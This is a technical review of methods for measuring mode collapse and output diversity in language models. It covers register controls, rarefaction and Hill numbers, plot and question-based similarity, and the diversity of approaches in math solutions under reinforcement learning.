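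A computer grammar of English analysed every sentence at several levels. A *syntactic construction* is a way of combining words, such as a verb with its object. A *lexical type* is a class of words that behave alike in a sentence, and a *lexical entry* is an item in the grammar's dictionary. The noun "law", for example, has one entry for ordinary uses and another, of a different type, for uses with a "that" clause, as in "a law that…".

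| | Human text | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of syntactic constructions | 3.342 | 3.221 to 3.284 |
| Entropy of lexical types | 4.727 | 4.700 to 4.877 |
| Lexical entries that the other side did not use | 5,302 to 6,212 | 2,015 to 2,745 |

The last row compares the human text with one model at a time, in samples of 25,000 sentences.

People used a wider range of constructions than any of the models. They used more participial clauses ("having tried that") and compound modifiers ("right-handed"), while the models relied more on basic clause structures. But five of the six models scored higher than people on lexical types.

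Lexical types are grammatical classes, so the models' higher entropy means only that they spread their words more evenly over these classes, not that they used more varied words. In individual entries, the human text was clearly richer than any one model's. Some of this advantage may come from length, since Zamaraeva and colleagues note that the human sentences were longer, so 25,000 of them contain more words.

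Combining the models changed the result again. A sample drawn from all six contained 2,398 entries that were absent from the human text, while the human text contained only 1,721 that were absent from the sample. But the entropy of the combined models' constructions was 3.265, still below the human figure. The models differed somewhat in vocabulary but had much the same grammatical preferences. A single "diversity of news text" score would hide this difference, and whether it ranked the models above or below the human text would depend on whether the researcher measured vocabulary or grammar.

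### Are haiku really the most collapsed poems?

Poetry makes it easier to hold register constant, because a prompt can name an exact form. Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics into 3,720 pairs, such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every pair, so that the results would not depend on one wording. Sixteen of these models then wrote a poem for every prompt, about 1.13 million poems in total.

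The similarity score was the Jaccard index, the number of distinct content words two poems share divided by the number of distinct content words in both combined. In one example, one model's haiku began "Cold stone walls confine" and another's began "Cold steel walls confine". By a hand count, the two poems have 19 distinct content words and share three ("cold", "walls" and "confine"), so their Jaccard index is 3/19, or 0.158.

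The main scores measured how similar poems were when they came from the same model, in the same form and on the same topic. Haiku were the most alike, with an average of 0.159, and couplets were the least alike, with 0.082. The other forms averaged between 0.10 and 0.136. Averages for the models ranged from 0.096 for Olmo 3.1 32B to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen3 models. Form therefore affected the score more than model did. A study that compared one model's haiku with another's couplets would mostly measure the difference between the two forms.

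Two random baselines help interpret these numbers. The first paired poems by the same model on the same topic but with randomly chosen forms. The second paired poems with the same form and topic but by randomly chosen models. Every form and every model scored above both baselines. The gap over the first suggests that poems share more words when they share a form. The gap over the second suggests that each model repeats itself more than the form and topic require, since other models answered the same requests in different words.

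Matthews and Hamilton infer that haiku show greater collapse than couplets. But haiku are very short and have strict conventions, and the study did not match poems for length.

Shortness could raise or lower the Jaccard index. If two poems each take *m* distinct words at random from a pool of *V* words, they share about *m*²/*V* of them, and the index is roughly *m*/(2*V* − *m*). With a pool of 100 words, the index is about 0.05 for poems of 10 words and 0.25 for poems of 40, so the short poems look less alike. But poets don't pick words at random, and short poems look more alike if all poems about prison share the same four obvious words and no others. The index is then 4/16, or 0.25, for poems of 10 words and 4/76, or about 0.05, for poems of 40.

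Couplets scored lowest even though a single couplet has only two lines, which is some evidence that shortness is not the whole explanation. This assumes that the models wrote one couplet when asked for one, rather than several stanzas.

The conventions of haiku may matter more. Seventeen syllables leave little room for long words, and the tradition favours brief images of nature, so haiku by different people might also overlap more than their couplets do. Adding free verse of about a dozen words on the same topics to the study would help show how much of the similarity comes from shortness alone. Adding human haiku and couplets on those topics would help show how much comes from the forms. Without these comparisons, the ranking of the forms can't be read as a ranking of how far each has collapsed.

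Individual words are clearer evidence of collapse. "Plea" appears in 26% to 53% of each Gemma 3 model's poems, but in no more than 2% of any other model's. All the models answered the same prompts, so neither the forms nor the topics can require the word. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but this is harder to interpret because human poets may also use the word often.

The study compares model and human poems only on how heavily they rely on common words. Counting each word once per poem, the most frequent 1% of content words made up 46.3% to 61.5% of occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 24.9% in published human poems. But there were only 1,442 human poems, not balanced by form or topic, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection has more distinct words, so its top 1% also contains more words (for example, 500 out of 50,000 instead of 100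 out of 10,000). Drawing 1,442 poems from each model would remove the difference in size, but not in form or topic.

### Ways to control for register

Matched prompts are the easiest control to apply. If every model answers the same requests, differences in what users ask for cannot affect the comparison. The models can still answer in different registers, for instance if only one adds headings to a short story. A prompt that prescribes the register in detail reduces this problem, but it removes some of the choices in which collapse might appear. Matched prompts also hold the topic constant, but they don't show how much of the similarity between outputs comes from the shared topic and how much from a shared voice.

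Researchers can instead sort the outputs into strata by register and compare only within each one. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) notes that people or programs can assign the register labels. Stratifying makes the samples smaller and introduces labelling errors. The program in *GPAT*, which looks for four-character strings typical of science or narrative, labelled about 93% of test texts correctly when they belonged to one of those two genres. Of 50 history texts, it put 35 with narrative and 15 with science. Similar texts can therefore end up in different strata when the available labels don't fit them. For long outputs, labelling passages would be better than labelling whole texts, since a report may contain a story, a table and a set of instructions. As with length, stratification fails if the models never write in the same register.

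A human baseline in the same register shows how much repetition is normal there. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* divides the difference between model and human text by a measure of how much two consecutive passages of human text differ, so that ordinary human variation doesn't look like a failure of the model. The benchmark also counts it as a failure if the model texts vary much less than the human texts, even if their average style is right.

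Good human baselines are hard to collect, because enough people must answer the same requests at similar lengths. Researchers also have to decide whether to compare a model with one writer or with many. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that 12 *New York Times* journalists differed from one another more than a journalist typically differed from a model, while the models differed little among themselves. The result held when they balanced the amounts of text. A newspaper is therefore likely to be more varied than any one of its journalists, and it is the better comparison if the concern is that millions of people now get their text from one model. To test whether a model repeats itself more than a person would, researchers need many texts by the same writer.

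The most direct way to control for register is to have one language model rewrite all the outputs in the same style before scoring them. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models polished or rephrased human texts, the styles became more alike while the meaning was preserved. But the rewriting model also introduces changes of its own. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when models made only minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Its qualitative analysis also found a shift from first-person narrative toward impersonal argument. A rewrite could therefore turn a letter from a lost dog's owner and a neighbour's account of the same search into nearly the same story, removing a difference in point of view that was part of the content.

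Rewriting also gives all the texts a common style, which can raise embedding similarity across the whole collection and make differences in content harder to detect. Before relying on this control, a researcher could rewrite human texts with known differences in plot and check that the score still separates them.

### When a narrow register is part of the collapse

All these controls remove the effect of register, so they can miss the loss of variety when a model answers every open request in the same polished, impersonal style. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Style can carry clues about a writer's identity, personality and mental health, so this loss matters even if the ideas stay the same.

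Controlling for register can completely hide a loss of variety in register. Suppose a base model answers a request for a lost-dog story with a letter, a police report, a fairy tale or a news item, equally often, and uses three equally common plots in each. After post-training, the model writes only news items, still with three plots. Comparing only the news items shows three plots before and after, and so no collapse, although the number of combinations of register and plot has fallen from 12 to 3.

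Entropy lets us report register diversity and plot diversity separately. By the chain rule, the joint entropy of register and plot is the entropy of register plus the average entropy of plots within a register. Here the joint entropy falls from log 4 + log 3 to log 3, and the whole loss is in register. If the model had kept all four registers but used only one plot, the entropy of register would have stayed at log 4 and the loss would have been in plots.

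Whether a loss of variety in register counts as mode collapse depends on the request. Someone who asks for a proof or a lease has chosen the register, and a model that keeps to it is doing what the user wants. A request for "something about a lost dog" leaves the register open, so always answering with the same kind of story is collapse. The controls work much better for requests that set the register than for those that leave it open.

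Post-training may also narrow content partly through register. In the experiment with random news items, the chat template led models to write mostly about science. A researcher who compared only outputs in chat format would exclude this effect, even though most people use these models through chat.

Cleaning the data raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Matthews and Hamilton removed titles, comments and other additions from 39% of the poems before scoring them, which is reasonable because the prompts asked for the poem alone. But the titles were repetitive too. Eleven models gave a total of 1,219 poems the title "The Weight of Light", and the main similarity scores leave out that repetition.

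## Can the corrections be applied to ideas and plots instead of words?

A researcher could apply HD-D to metaphors, settings or plot events, because its formula needs only the number of times each kind of thing occurs. From those counts, it calculates the expected share of different kinds in a small random sample. Applying it this way would bring it much closer to measuring mode collapse. The counts would be harder to get than word counts, because someone has to judge whether two stories have the same plot, while a computer can match words by their spelling.

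### What an index needs from its units

The units must be countable and suit the question. Suppose a model writes eight lost-dog stories with four events each, and the 32 events are eight floods, eight rail strikes, eight quarrels and eight court cases. If every story contains one of each, the set has collapsed completely. Alternatively, two stories might contain only floods, two only strikes, two only quarrels and two only court cases. HD-D for the pooled events is the same in both cases. If the unit is the whole story, the collapsed set contains one kind of story and the other set contains four.

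Sorting the units into kinds must also be reliable. Anyone sorting metaphors has to decide whether "time is a river" and "time is a stream" are one idea or two, and be consistent every time. Some things don't sort neatly, because two of them can resemble a third without resembling each other. A river and a stream of traffic both resemble a stream, but few readers would group rivers with traffic.

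The sample size has to fit the data. HD-D usually samples 42 units, which is impossible with ten stories. When the units are whole outputs, a natural sample size is the number of answers a user is likely to look at.

Segment indices need a meaningful order as well. The events of a story have one, but ten answers to the same prompt do not.

### Which indices carry over

HD-D carries over best. Its use of random sampling suits outputs better than words, because rollouts for one prompt under fixed settings are independent draws from the same distribution, whereas writers do not choose words at random. If a researcher sorts 50 rollouts into ideas, the expected number of distinct ideas in a random sample of five is an unbiased estimate of how many a user would see by asking five times. When each output counts as one unit, its length in words does not enter the formula. Simpson's *D* carries over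 for the same reason and becomes the probability that two outputs express the same idea.

MATTR makes no sense for a set of rollouts because it depends on their order, which is arbitrary. Suppose three of six answers are about a river and three are about a thief. With a window of two, MATTR is 1.00 if the two subjects alternate in the file and 0.60 if the river answers all come first. MATTR could be useful within one long story, since a falling score over windows of ten events would show where the plot began to loop.

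MTLD has the same problem with order. Its threshold of 0.72 is also a problem because researchers chose it for words. A story with twelve different events never completes a segment, so the calculation divides twelve by zero. A researcher would need a new threshold and long stories in which events recur.

Of the corrections, the transformations carry over worst to ideas and plots. They rely on a fixed law of vocabulary growth, such as the square root behind Guiraud's *R*, and nobody has established one for ideas. Some inventories cannot grow, such as the nine genres into which Solati Dehkordi and Lampos sort stories. A model that uses all nine has an *R* of 2.8 after ten stories and 0.28 after a thousand, although its range of genres has not changed.

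### Rarefaction, and a ranking that reverses

Ecologists use a version of this calculation, called rarefaction, to compare a catch of 1,000 insects with a catch of 100. In 1971 Stuart Hurlbert published the exact formula for the expected number of species in a random sample of *n* individuals. That number equals HD-D multiplied by *n*.

In "The Nonconcept of Species Diversity", Hurlbert warned that different indices can rank the same two communities in opposite orders, so calling one more diverse means little without naming the measure. He preferred quantities with a plain meaning, such as the expected number of species in a sample of a given size. But rankings by this quantity can also change with sample size, as rankings by vocabulary indices do.

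Suppose two models each answer a prompt 16 times. Model A gives two ideas eight times each. Model B gives one idea 13 times and three other ideas once each.

| Answers in the sample | Expected ideas, model A | Expected ideas, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 |

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. In model A, 64 of these pairs contain two different ideas, so the expected number of distinct ideas in a sample of two answers is 1 + 64/120, or 1.53. In model B, 42 pairs do, which gives 1.35. A sample of eight answers from model B always includes the common idea, because only three answers contain a different one, and each of the three rare ideas has an even chance of appearing. The expected number is therefore 1 + 3/2, or 2.50, while model A's cannot exceed 2 because its answers contain only two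 ideas.

A user who asks twice will see more variety from model A, but one who asks eight times will see more from model B. The right sample size depends on the purpose. Someone worried about many people receiving the same answer should care most about small samples, where model B does badly, while someone who wants a long list of suggestions should care about large ones. A single number hides this choice, so a study should report the whole curve of variety against sample size and state where the models' ranking reverses.

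Sorting errors also do the most damage at the right-hand end of the curve. If two of model B's rare ideas were really the common idea in odd wording, its counts would be 15 and 1. Correcting those two mistakes in sixteen would lower the expected number of distinct ideas in a sample of eight from 2.50 to 1.50, which is below model A's, and so remove the reversal.

### Hill numbers and coverage

Hill numbers, which take their name from the ecologist Mark Hill, offer another way to show the whole pattern. If *p* is an idea's share of the outputs, the Hill number of order *q* is

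(Σ *p*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

It is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of the same order and, like the Vendi score, can be read as an effective number, in this case of ideas. The formula divides by zero at order 1, but its limit as the order approaches 1 is the exponential of Shannon entropy.

| Order | Weight of rare ideas | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as common ones | 2 | 4 |
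| 1 | In proportion to their share | 2 | 1.99 |
| 2 | Very little | 2 | 1.49 |

Model B has twice as many ideas as model A at order 0, ties with it at order 1 and falls behind at order 2. Many studies report only entropy, which would make these two models look identical. The order-0 number keeps growing as a researcher collects more outputs, so comparisons at low orders still require equal sample sizes.

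Equal samples can also be unfair because sixteen outputs may include nearly all of one model's ideas but only some of another's. In 2012 the ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost therefore proposed comparing samples at equal coverage, which here means the probability that the next output repeats an idea already in the sample. A simple estimate is 1 minus the share of outputs whose idea occurs only once. Coverage is 1 for model A and 1 − 3/16, or 0.81, for model B, so roughly one in five further answers from model B should contain a new idea. Model A reaches a coverage of 0.81 after two or three answers, having produced about 1.7 ideas, compared with model B's four.

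Coverage also shows when a sample is too small to be very informative. If a researcher sorts plots into such narrow kinds that all ten sampled stories fall into different ones, estimated coverage is zero and the rarefaction curve is a straight line, so the researcher can't tell whether the model has a hundred plots or a million. This will happen often with long stories, since any two differ in some detail, and the only remedies are to sample more rollouts or use broader kinds.

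### Sorting whole answers into ideas

The most direct way to apply the corrections is to give every output a single label. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, a story with the same plot and new character names is not a new answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100.

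The program sorts ten answers into groups by comparing each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. The score is the number of groups. Over 1,100 prompts, average scores for twenty models ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the test.

Every model gives ten answers, so sample size does not distort the comparison. But the score is only the last point of a rarefaction curve, and the other nine points could be calculated from the group sizes alone.

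The main text of *NoveltyBench* reports that the classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of test pairs, but its appendix gives 71%. Errors at such rates can raise low group counts and reduce high ones. If the classifier got one comparison in five wrong, independently each time, the sorting procedure would put ten versions of one idea into about 2.0 groups on average, and ten different ideas into only about 5.5. Some published averages are below 2.0 and others are above 5.5, so the real errors cannot be spread so evenly. Near-copies are probably easy to recognise. Still, a small difference between two models could arise because the classifier matches one model's phrasing less reliably.

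People agree more when they sort stories by a single aspect than when they judge a story's overall value to a user. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had a language model choose among nine genres, three styles and three tones. It agreed with human annotators 89.86% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (91.63%). But with these fixed categories, no set of stories can be counted as having more than three tones. Springer and colleagues avoid this limit by using open-ended one-word labels for attributes such as imagery and cultural context, but such labels can split one kind into several, for example if the labeller writes "forest" for one story and "woods" for the next.

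### Plot elements inside a story

Two stories can share a scene but differ elsewhere, and a single label for each story cannot show this. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, look for such partial overlaps. In one example, GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost traveller asks a policeman the way. In the original, the policeman tells him to give it up. In 50 of the continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

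The main study used 50 prompts with stories from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes, along with versions by two language models. Xu and colleagues cut the Reddit stories into segments of 50 words and the summaries into segments of 30. From every point before a given segment, a model wrote 20 new continuations, and GPT-4 judged whether each one contained a similar plot element. If *pⱼ* is the share that did so among continuations from point *j*, the segment's score is

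Σ 0.9^*j* × (−log *pⱼ*) / Σ 0.9^*j*.

A segment scores low if it recurs across continuations, especially those that started early in the story and so had little context. Segments written by people scored much higher than those written by models.

This score has passed part of the test for a measure of mode collapse. Xu and colleagues had a model paraphrase ten human stories without changing their content, and the score dropped by only 4% on average, compared with 15% for perplexity. GPT-4's judgements of similarity also correlated at 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.33 for Self-BLEU. But that comparison used only 20 pairs, and agreement among the judges was only fair (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a larger check on 159 segments, the score correlated at 0.55 with how surprising people found each segment.

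Sample size matters here as much as it does for model A and model B. With 20 continuations, a single match gives *p* = 0.05, so the segment contributes 3.0 to the average. In the published example, segments with no match score 13.82, which is −log of one in a million, so a single match can change a segment's score by almost 11 points. Xu and colleagues also built a story by repeatedly choosing the most unusual of 100 candidate segments. It reached the human level when they scored it with 20 continuations, but with 100 it scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

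The method is also hard to extend to long outputs. A 500-word story has ten segments and needs 910 calls to a language model, which cost about US$7 at the prices in the paper. The number of calls grows with the square of the length, so a 20,000-word story would need about 1.6 million. Longer continuations are also more likely to contain a match. If each segment of a continuation has a 2% chance of echoing the original, the chance of at least one echo is 18% with ten segments and 55% with forty.

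### Questions that a text answers

Two stories can share a structure even if their events differ. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares texts by the questions their passages answer, such as why someone kept a secret. It draws on a linguistic theory that a text progresses by answering a series of unspoken questions. GPT-4o divides each text into segments, removes names and other details, and writes one or two questions for each segment. It then looks for sentences in the other text that answer them. Two segments match if each answers enough of the other's questions.

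Six linguistics students did the same task by hand, which produced labels for 3,584 pairs of segments. The automatic matches reached an F1 score of 0.38 against these labels, where 1 would mean finding every match the students found and no others. Embedding similarity reached 0.29, and asking the smaller model GPT-4o-mini to rate similarity reached 0.36. The students often disagreed about which passages answered a question, with an average overlap of 0.56, so the low score is partly due to the difficulty of the task. The score is still too low for counting kinds, since a few wrong matches can merge or split whole groups.

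Namuduri and colleagues found that models reuse structures more than people do, and that the models' structures resemble one another more than they resemble human ones. Length may explain some of this, because the human texts were 2.7 times as long as the models'. In a longer text, the answer to a question may be scattered over more segments, which weakens each match.

### Comparing the structure of whole stories

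In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 10,272 human stories, derived a prompt from each and had five models write stories from those prompts. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. A language model answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it jumps about in time and whether the hero's choices settle the ending. The answers turn each story into a list of numbers, and human stories lay 22% farther from their own average than the models' stories lay from theirs.

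The labels looked reliable. On 240 items, kappa between people and the model averaged 0.84, and repeated runs of the model gave nearly the same answers. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, shows how much can still depend on them. He compared the average distance between different models' stories for the same prompt, *D*(same), with the distance between stories for similar but different prompts, *D*(matched). His index is

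(*D*(matched) − *D*(same)) / *D*(matched).

The index was 0.41 over 51,240 stories and 213 features, so stories for the same prompt were 41% closer. It does not separate collapse from following instructions, because a shared prompt also fixes much of the plot. The index fell to 0.25 and then to 0.17 when prompts were matched more strictly, but each stricter rule also left a smaller and different set of prompts.

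Sedaghat Payam then relabelled 14 features in 400 of the stories by reviewing AI-assisted labels himself. In the 200 stories for which he could compare individual labels, his matched the original ones exactly 85.5% of the time for whether the story uses the first or third person, but 28.5% for whether the hero takes the initiative. They matched 2.5% of the time for the relationship types in a story, a strict test because the whole list had to match. On the same stories and features, the index was 0.380 with the original labels and 0.187 with his.

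Either set of labels could be wrong, and his come from only one person. But the original labeller may favour middle options, since the original label was often "mixed" where he wrote that the hero mostly takes the initiative. That bias would make any collection of stories look more uniform. A comparison between models would still be valid if the bias were the same for all of them, but it might not be if one model's stories were longer or harder to summarise.

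Instead of sorting stories into kinds, D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, show a judge a reference story and two others, and ask which of the two is closer to it in plot. People find such comparisons easier than scoring. Two annotators agreed on 86% of 100 triplets, and three automatic methods agreed with people on 77% to 82%. When the reference story was by a model and the other two were by a human and a different model, people picked the model's story as closer 91% of the time. The human stories were all 200 to 300 words long, so that length would not affect the judgements, and the models were given a word limit.

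Without kinds, though, rarefaction can't be applied, and the results depend on which other stories are in the pool. D K and Hatzel compared the same human stories with different sets of alternatives, using a language model as the judge. A human story was closest to another human story in 6.8% of comparisons when the alternatives came from leading commercial models, but in 50% when they came from versions of a small open model.

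Plot comparisons can also include the order of events. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) labels Chinese fiction with a fixed set of plot functions, a method associated with the folklorist Vladimir Propp. Five continuations by a DeepSeek model followed the same sequence: amnesia, new information, a growing conflict, a new power and the outcome of a battle. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) represents each story as a graph of events and has a language model estimate how many insertions, deletions and relabellings would turn one graph into another. According to the paper, this distance agrees better with judgements of structural diversity than semantic scores do. But it is sensitive to length. If a twenty-event story begins with all ten events of a shorter one, their graphs differ by at least ten insertions, so the pair looks diverse only because one story is longer.

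### Do long texts yield coarser units?

A longer story has more events, so it has more distinct events and more chances to share one with another story. Researchers can correct for this by drawing the same number of events, say eight, from every story, but this does not correct for differences in how much of the story each event covers. If a language model lists the main events of a 500-word story, it may include "the dog slips its lead on the bridge" and "a boatman sees it swimming". For a 20,000-word story, it may write only "the dog gets lost". That description fits many more stories, so long outputs would look more alike even if their details were just as varied.

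There are signs that this happens. The averages in *QUDsim* give the following rates:

| | Model texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 455 | 1,216 |
| Words per segment | 72 | 123 |
| Questions | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Questions per 100 words | 2.1 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o divided the longer texts into larger segments and wrote fewer questions for the same amount of text. But there were only ten human texts, and people may use more words to make each point, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of authorship.

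*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem because all 2,000 of its stories come from language models. An automatic extractor found an average of 11.7 main events per story. Across models, the average gap between events ranged from 220 to 661 characters, while the average number of events ranged only from 9.1 to 13.5. The gaps were a fairly steady share of story length, between 3.2% and 5.1%. The extractor seems to have spread a similar number of events over each story regardless of length, although some models may really tell their stories more slowly. Human annotators accepted 91.9% of the extracted events in a sample of 30 stories, but this check did not measure how many events the extractor missed.

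Researchers have partly worked around the problem. *Echoes in AI* uses 50-word segments, which don't get coarser as stories get longer, though 50 words of dialogue usually contain less plot than 50 words of summary. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward a model for varied names but cap the number of names that count at the original model's average, so naming more people than that doesn't raise the reward. *StoryScope* applies the same 304 questions to every story, which fixes the number of units, but the answers can still shift with length because a longer story has more room for a flashback or a subplot. Russell and colleagues report that a classifier separated human from model stories equally well after they matched the lengths, with an F1 score of 93.2%. This is reassuring about detection, but they did not report the same check for how much the stories differ from one another.

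Two simple experiments would measure the effect directly. In a truncation test, the extractor reads the first 2,000 words of a story alone and then the whole 20,000-word story. The opening should yield the same events both times. If the extractor lists twelve events from the opening alone but only two from that part when it reads the whole story, its units have become coarser. In a splicing test, a researcher joins ten unrelated short stories into one document. If each story yields twelve events when read separately, the document should yield about 120. None of the studies described here reports either test, and there seems to be no published example of one.

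The instructions to the extractor would matter because "main events" is relative to the whole text. A careful human reader would also leave out more of the opening after finishing a long novel. For a diversity score, it is better to ask for the events in each 500-word passage separately, so that the level of detail is the same at every length. Events that unfold over several passages would then need a second round of extraction, at a coarser level of detail that is also the same for every text.

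## How can diversity be measured in reasoning traces?

Mathematical solutions are easier to compare than stories in one respect, because a researcher can keep only the correct ones and then check whether they use different strategies. It is still hard to tell a new strategy from new wording. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a problem from an American school competition about counting the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy splits the towers into three cases by the colour of the leftover cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another puts the leftover cube on top, which matches each tower with exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!), again 1,260. If a model wrote the first solution a hundred times, changing only the notation and the order of cases, a score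 based on wording would count this as diversity.

The boundary between strategies is partly a matter of judgement. One model counted all possible colourings and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. *Beyond Accuracy* counts this as a version of the three-case strategy, but another reader might call it a third strategy.

Researchers also have to decide which text to score. A reasoning model typically writes a long trace and then a short solution. The solution usually follows one line of argument, but the trace may try several, abandon some and check the answer another way, so one strategy label may not fit it. The most careful validation so far concerns short solutions. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes a method that splits each trace into sub-thoughts and draws it as a graph, with a node for every distinct answer the model proposed.

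### Why common scores mistake phrasing for strategy

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (algebra versus geometry), in how they set up the problem (an auxiliary function versus direct substitution), or in their viewpoint (coordinates versus classical geometry). For each of 20 competition problems from the MATH dataset, they selected four pairs of model-written solutions. Seventeen annotators judged the 80 pairs, and each pair received two independent labels. The two labels agreed for 80% of pairs overall and 91% in intermediate algebra, but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Lee and colleagues settled the 16 disagreements themselves.

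They compared these labels with two common scores, the cosine distance between embeddings and a distance based on shared two-word sequences. Both scores sometimes rated similar solutions as far apart and different solutions as close. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with much the same notation as the second. Both scores rated the second solution as closer to the third than to the first.

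One cause is that correct solutions restate the same conditions, define the same quantities and format the answer in the same way, whatever their approach. To measure this overlap, Lee and colleagues took each word in a solution, found the share of correct solutions to that problem that contained it, and averaged these shares. The median problem had an overlap of 61.2%. On problems with above-median overlap, both scores were much worse at distinguishing approaches.

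The other cause is paraphrase. A model rewrote solutions without changing their approach, for example by turning *y* = *mx* + *b* into *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0. Even these local changes pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than different-approach pairs. This comparison makes the scores look somewhat worse than they are, because the different-approach pairs kept their original wording. But it shows that a model could raise either score just by varying its notation.

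### A judge that sorts solutions by approach

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions to each problem so that they could label more solutions than people could. The model sorted up to eight solutions at a time, then compared one from each group and merged the groups that matched. They instructed it to merge when in doubt, because with earlier versions of the instructions it had separated solutions over differences in notation.

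The judge agreed with the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It was reliable on the 64 pairs where both annotators had given the same label, disagreeing on only 2. It must therefore have disagreed on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than guessing.

To exclude problems with only one workable approach, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem and kept the problem if a small model could reach the right answer with at least three distinct ones. About 33% of MATH training problems passed, compared with 49% in OlympiadBench, which is harder, and 0.7% in GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems.

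They then tested five scores on pairs of solution sets. Each set contained four solutions, and one set covered one more approach than the other. Two of the scores came from the first test. The other three were Self-BLEU, the share of distinct equations, and reasoning path divergence, a step-by-step distance explained below. All five usually separated one approach from two, but they did much worse at separating two from three or three from four.

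For scores that average distances over pairs, some of this drop follows from arithmetic. Four solutions make six pairs:

| Comparison | Different-approach pairs in the less varied set | Different-approach pairs in the more varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two approaches or three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three approaches or four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The sets differ by four pairs in the first comparison but by only one in the others, where the same noise in the distances therefore causes more errors. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the distances themselves, because these were also unreliable on single pairs. But the distances were about as accurate on single pairs as in the easiest set comparison. They are therefore imperfect even on single pairs, and averaging may explain why they do worse on more varied sets.

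### Coverage: the expected number of approaches

With the judge's groups, Lee and colleagues define coverage, or cov@*N*, as the expected number of distinct approaches in *N* correct solutions. If a researcher has *M* correct solutions and *nᵢ* of them use approach *i*, the estimate is

cov@*N* = Σ [1 − C(*M* − *nᵢ*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)].

This is the rarefaction formula (HD-D multiplied by the sample size), applied to approaches. Suppose 64 correct solutions fall into groups of 60, 3 and 1 by approach. A random sample of 16 always includes at least one solution from the largest group, includes at least one from the group of three with probability 0.585, and includes the single solution with probability 0.25. Coverage is therefore 1.83, although the model used three approaches.

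If extra algebra made one solution ten times longer, coverage would stay the same as long as the judge still put it in the same group. Nobody has tested the judge on solutions that differ this much in length.

Some evidence suggests that the approaches matter in practice. Lee and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model which approach to follow, collected 16 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 58.1% when all 16 solutions followed one approach and 64.9% when they covered four.

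### What training does to coverage

Lee and colleagues trained two base models on MATH problems for 100 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, while three other methods added a reward for diversity. The team measured coverage on 150 problems with *N* = 16.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model | 3B, mean of three runs (± SD) | 3B, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 | – | 2.13 |
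| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.79 |
| + embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.77 |
| + textual diversity | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.76 |
| + equation diversity | 1.88 | 1.57 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.71 |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than its base model. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the same result for the 3B model. The ranking of the four training methods is much less certain because it changes between judges and between runs.

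*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the textual and equation rewards. A solution's textual diversity is 1 minus its average BLEU overlap with the model's other solutions to the same problem. Its equation diversity is the share of its equations that appear in none of those other solutions. Only correct solutions earn the rewards. The method can be useful even if it doesn't widen the range of approaches. Hu and colleagues report that it raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts by 6.7 percentage points on one competition benchmark.

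To find out what the textual reward had changed, Lee and colleagues split textual diversity into two parts:

textual diversity = *α* × *w* + (1 − *α*) × *b*.

Here *α* is the share of solution pairs that use the same approach, *w* is the average distance between solutions that use the same approach, and *b* is the average distance between solutions that use different approaches. From step 25 to step 100 of training, 80.6% of the gain came from the increase in *w*.

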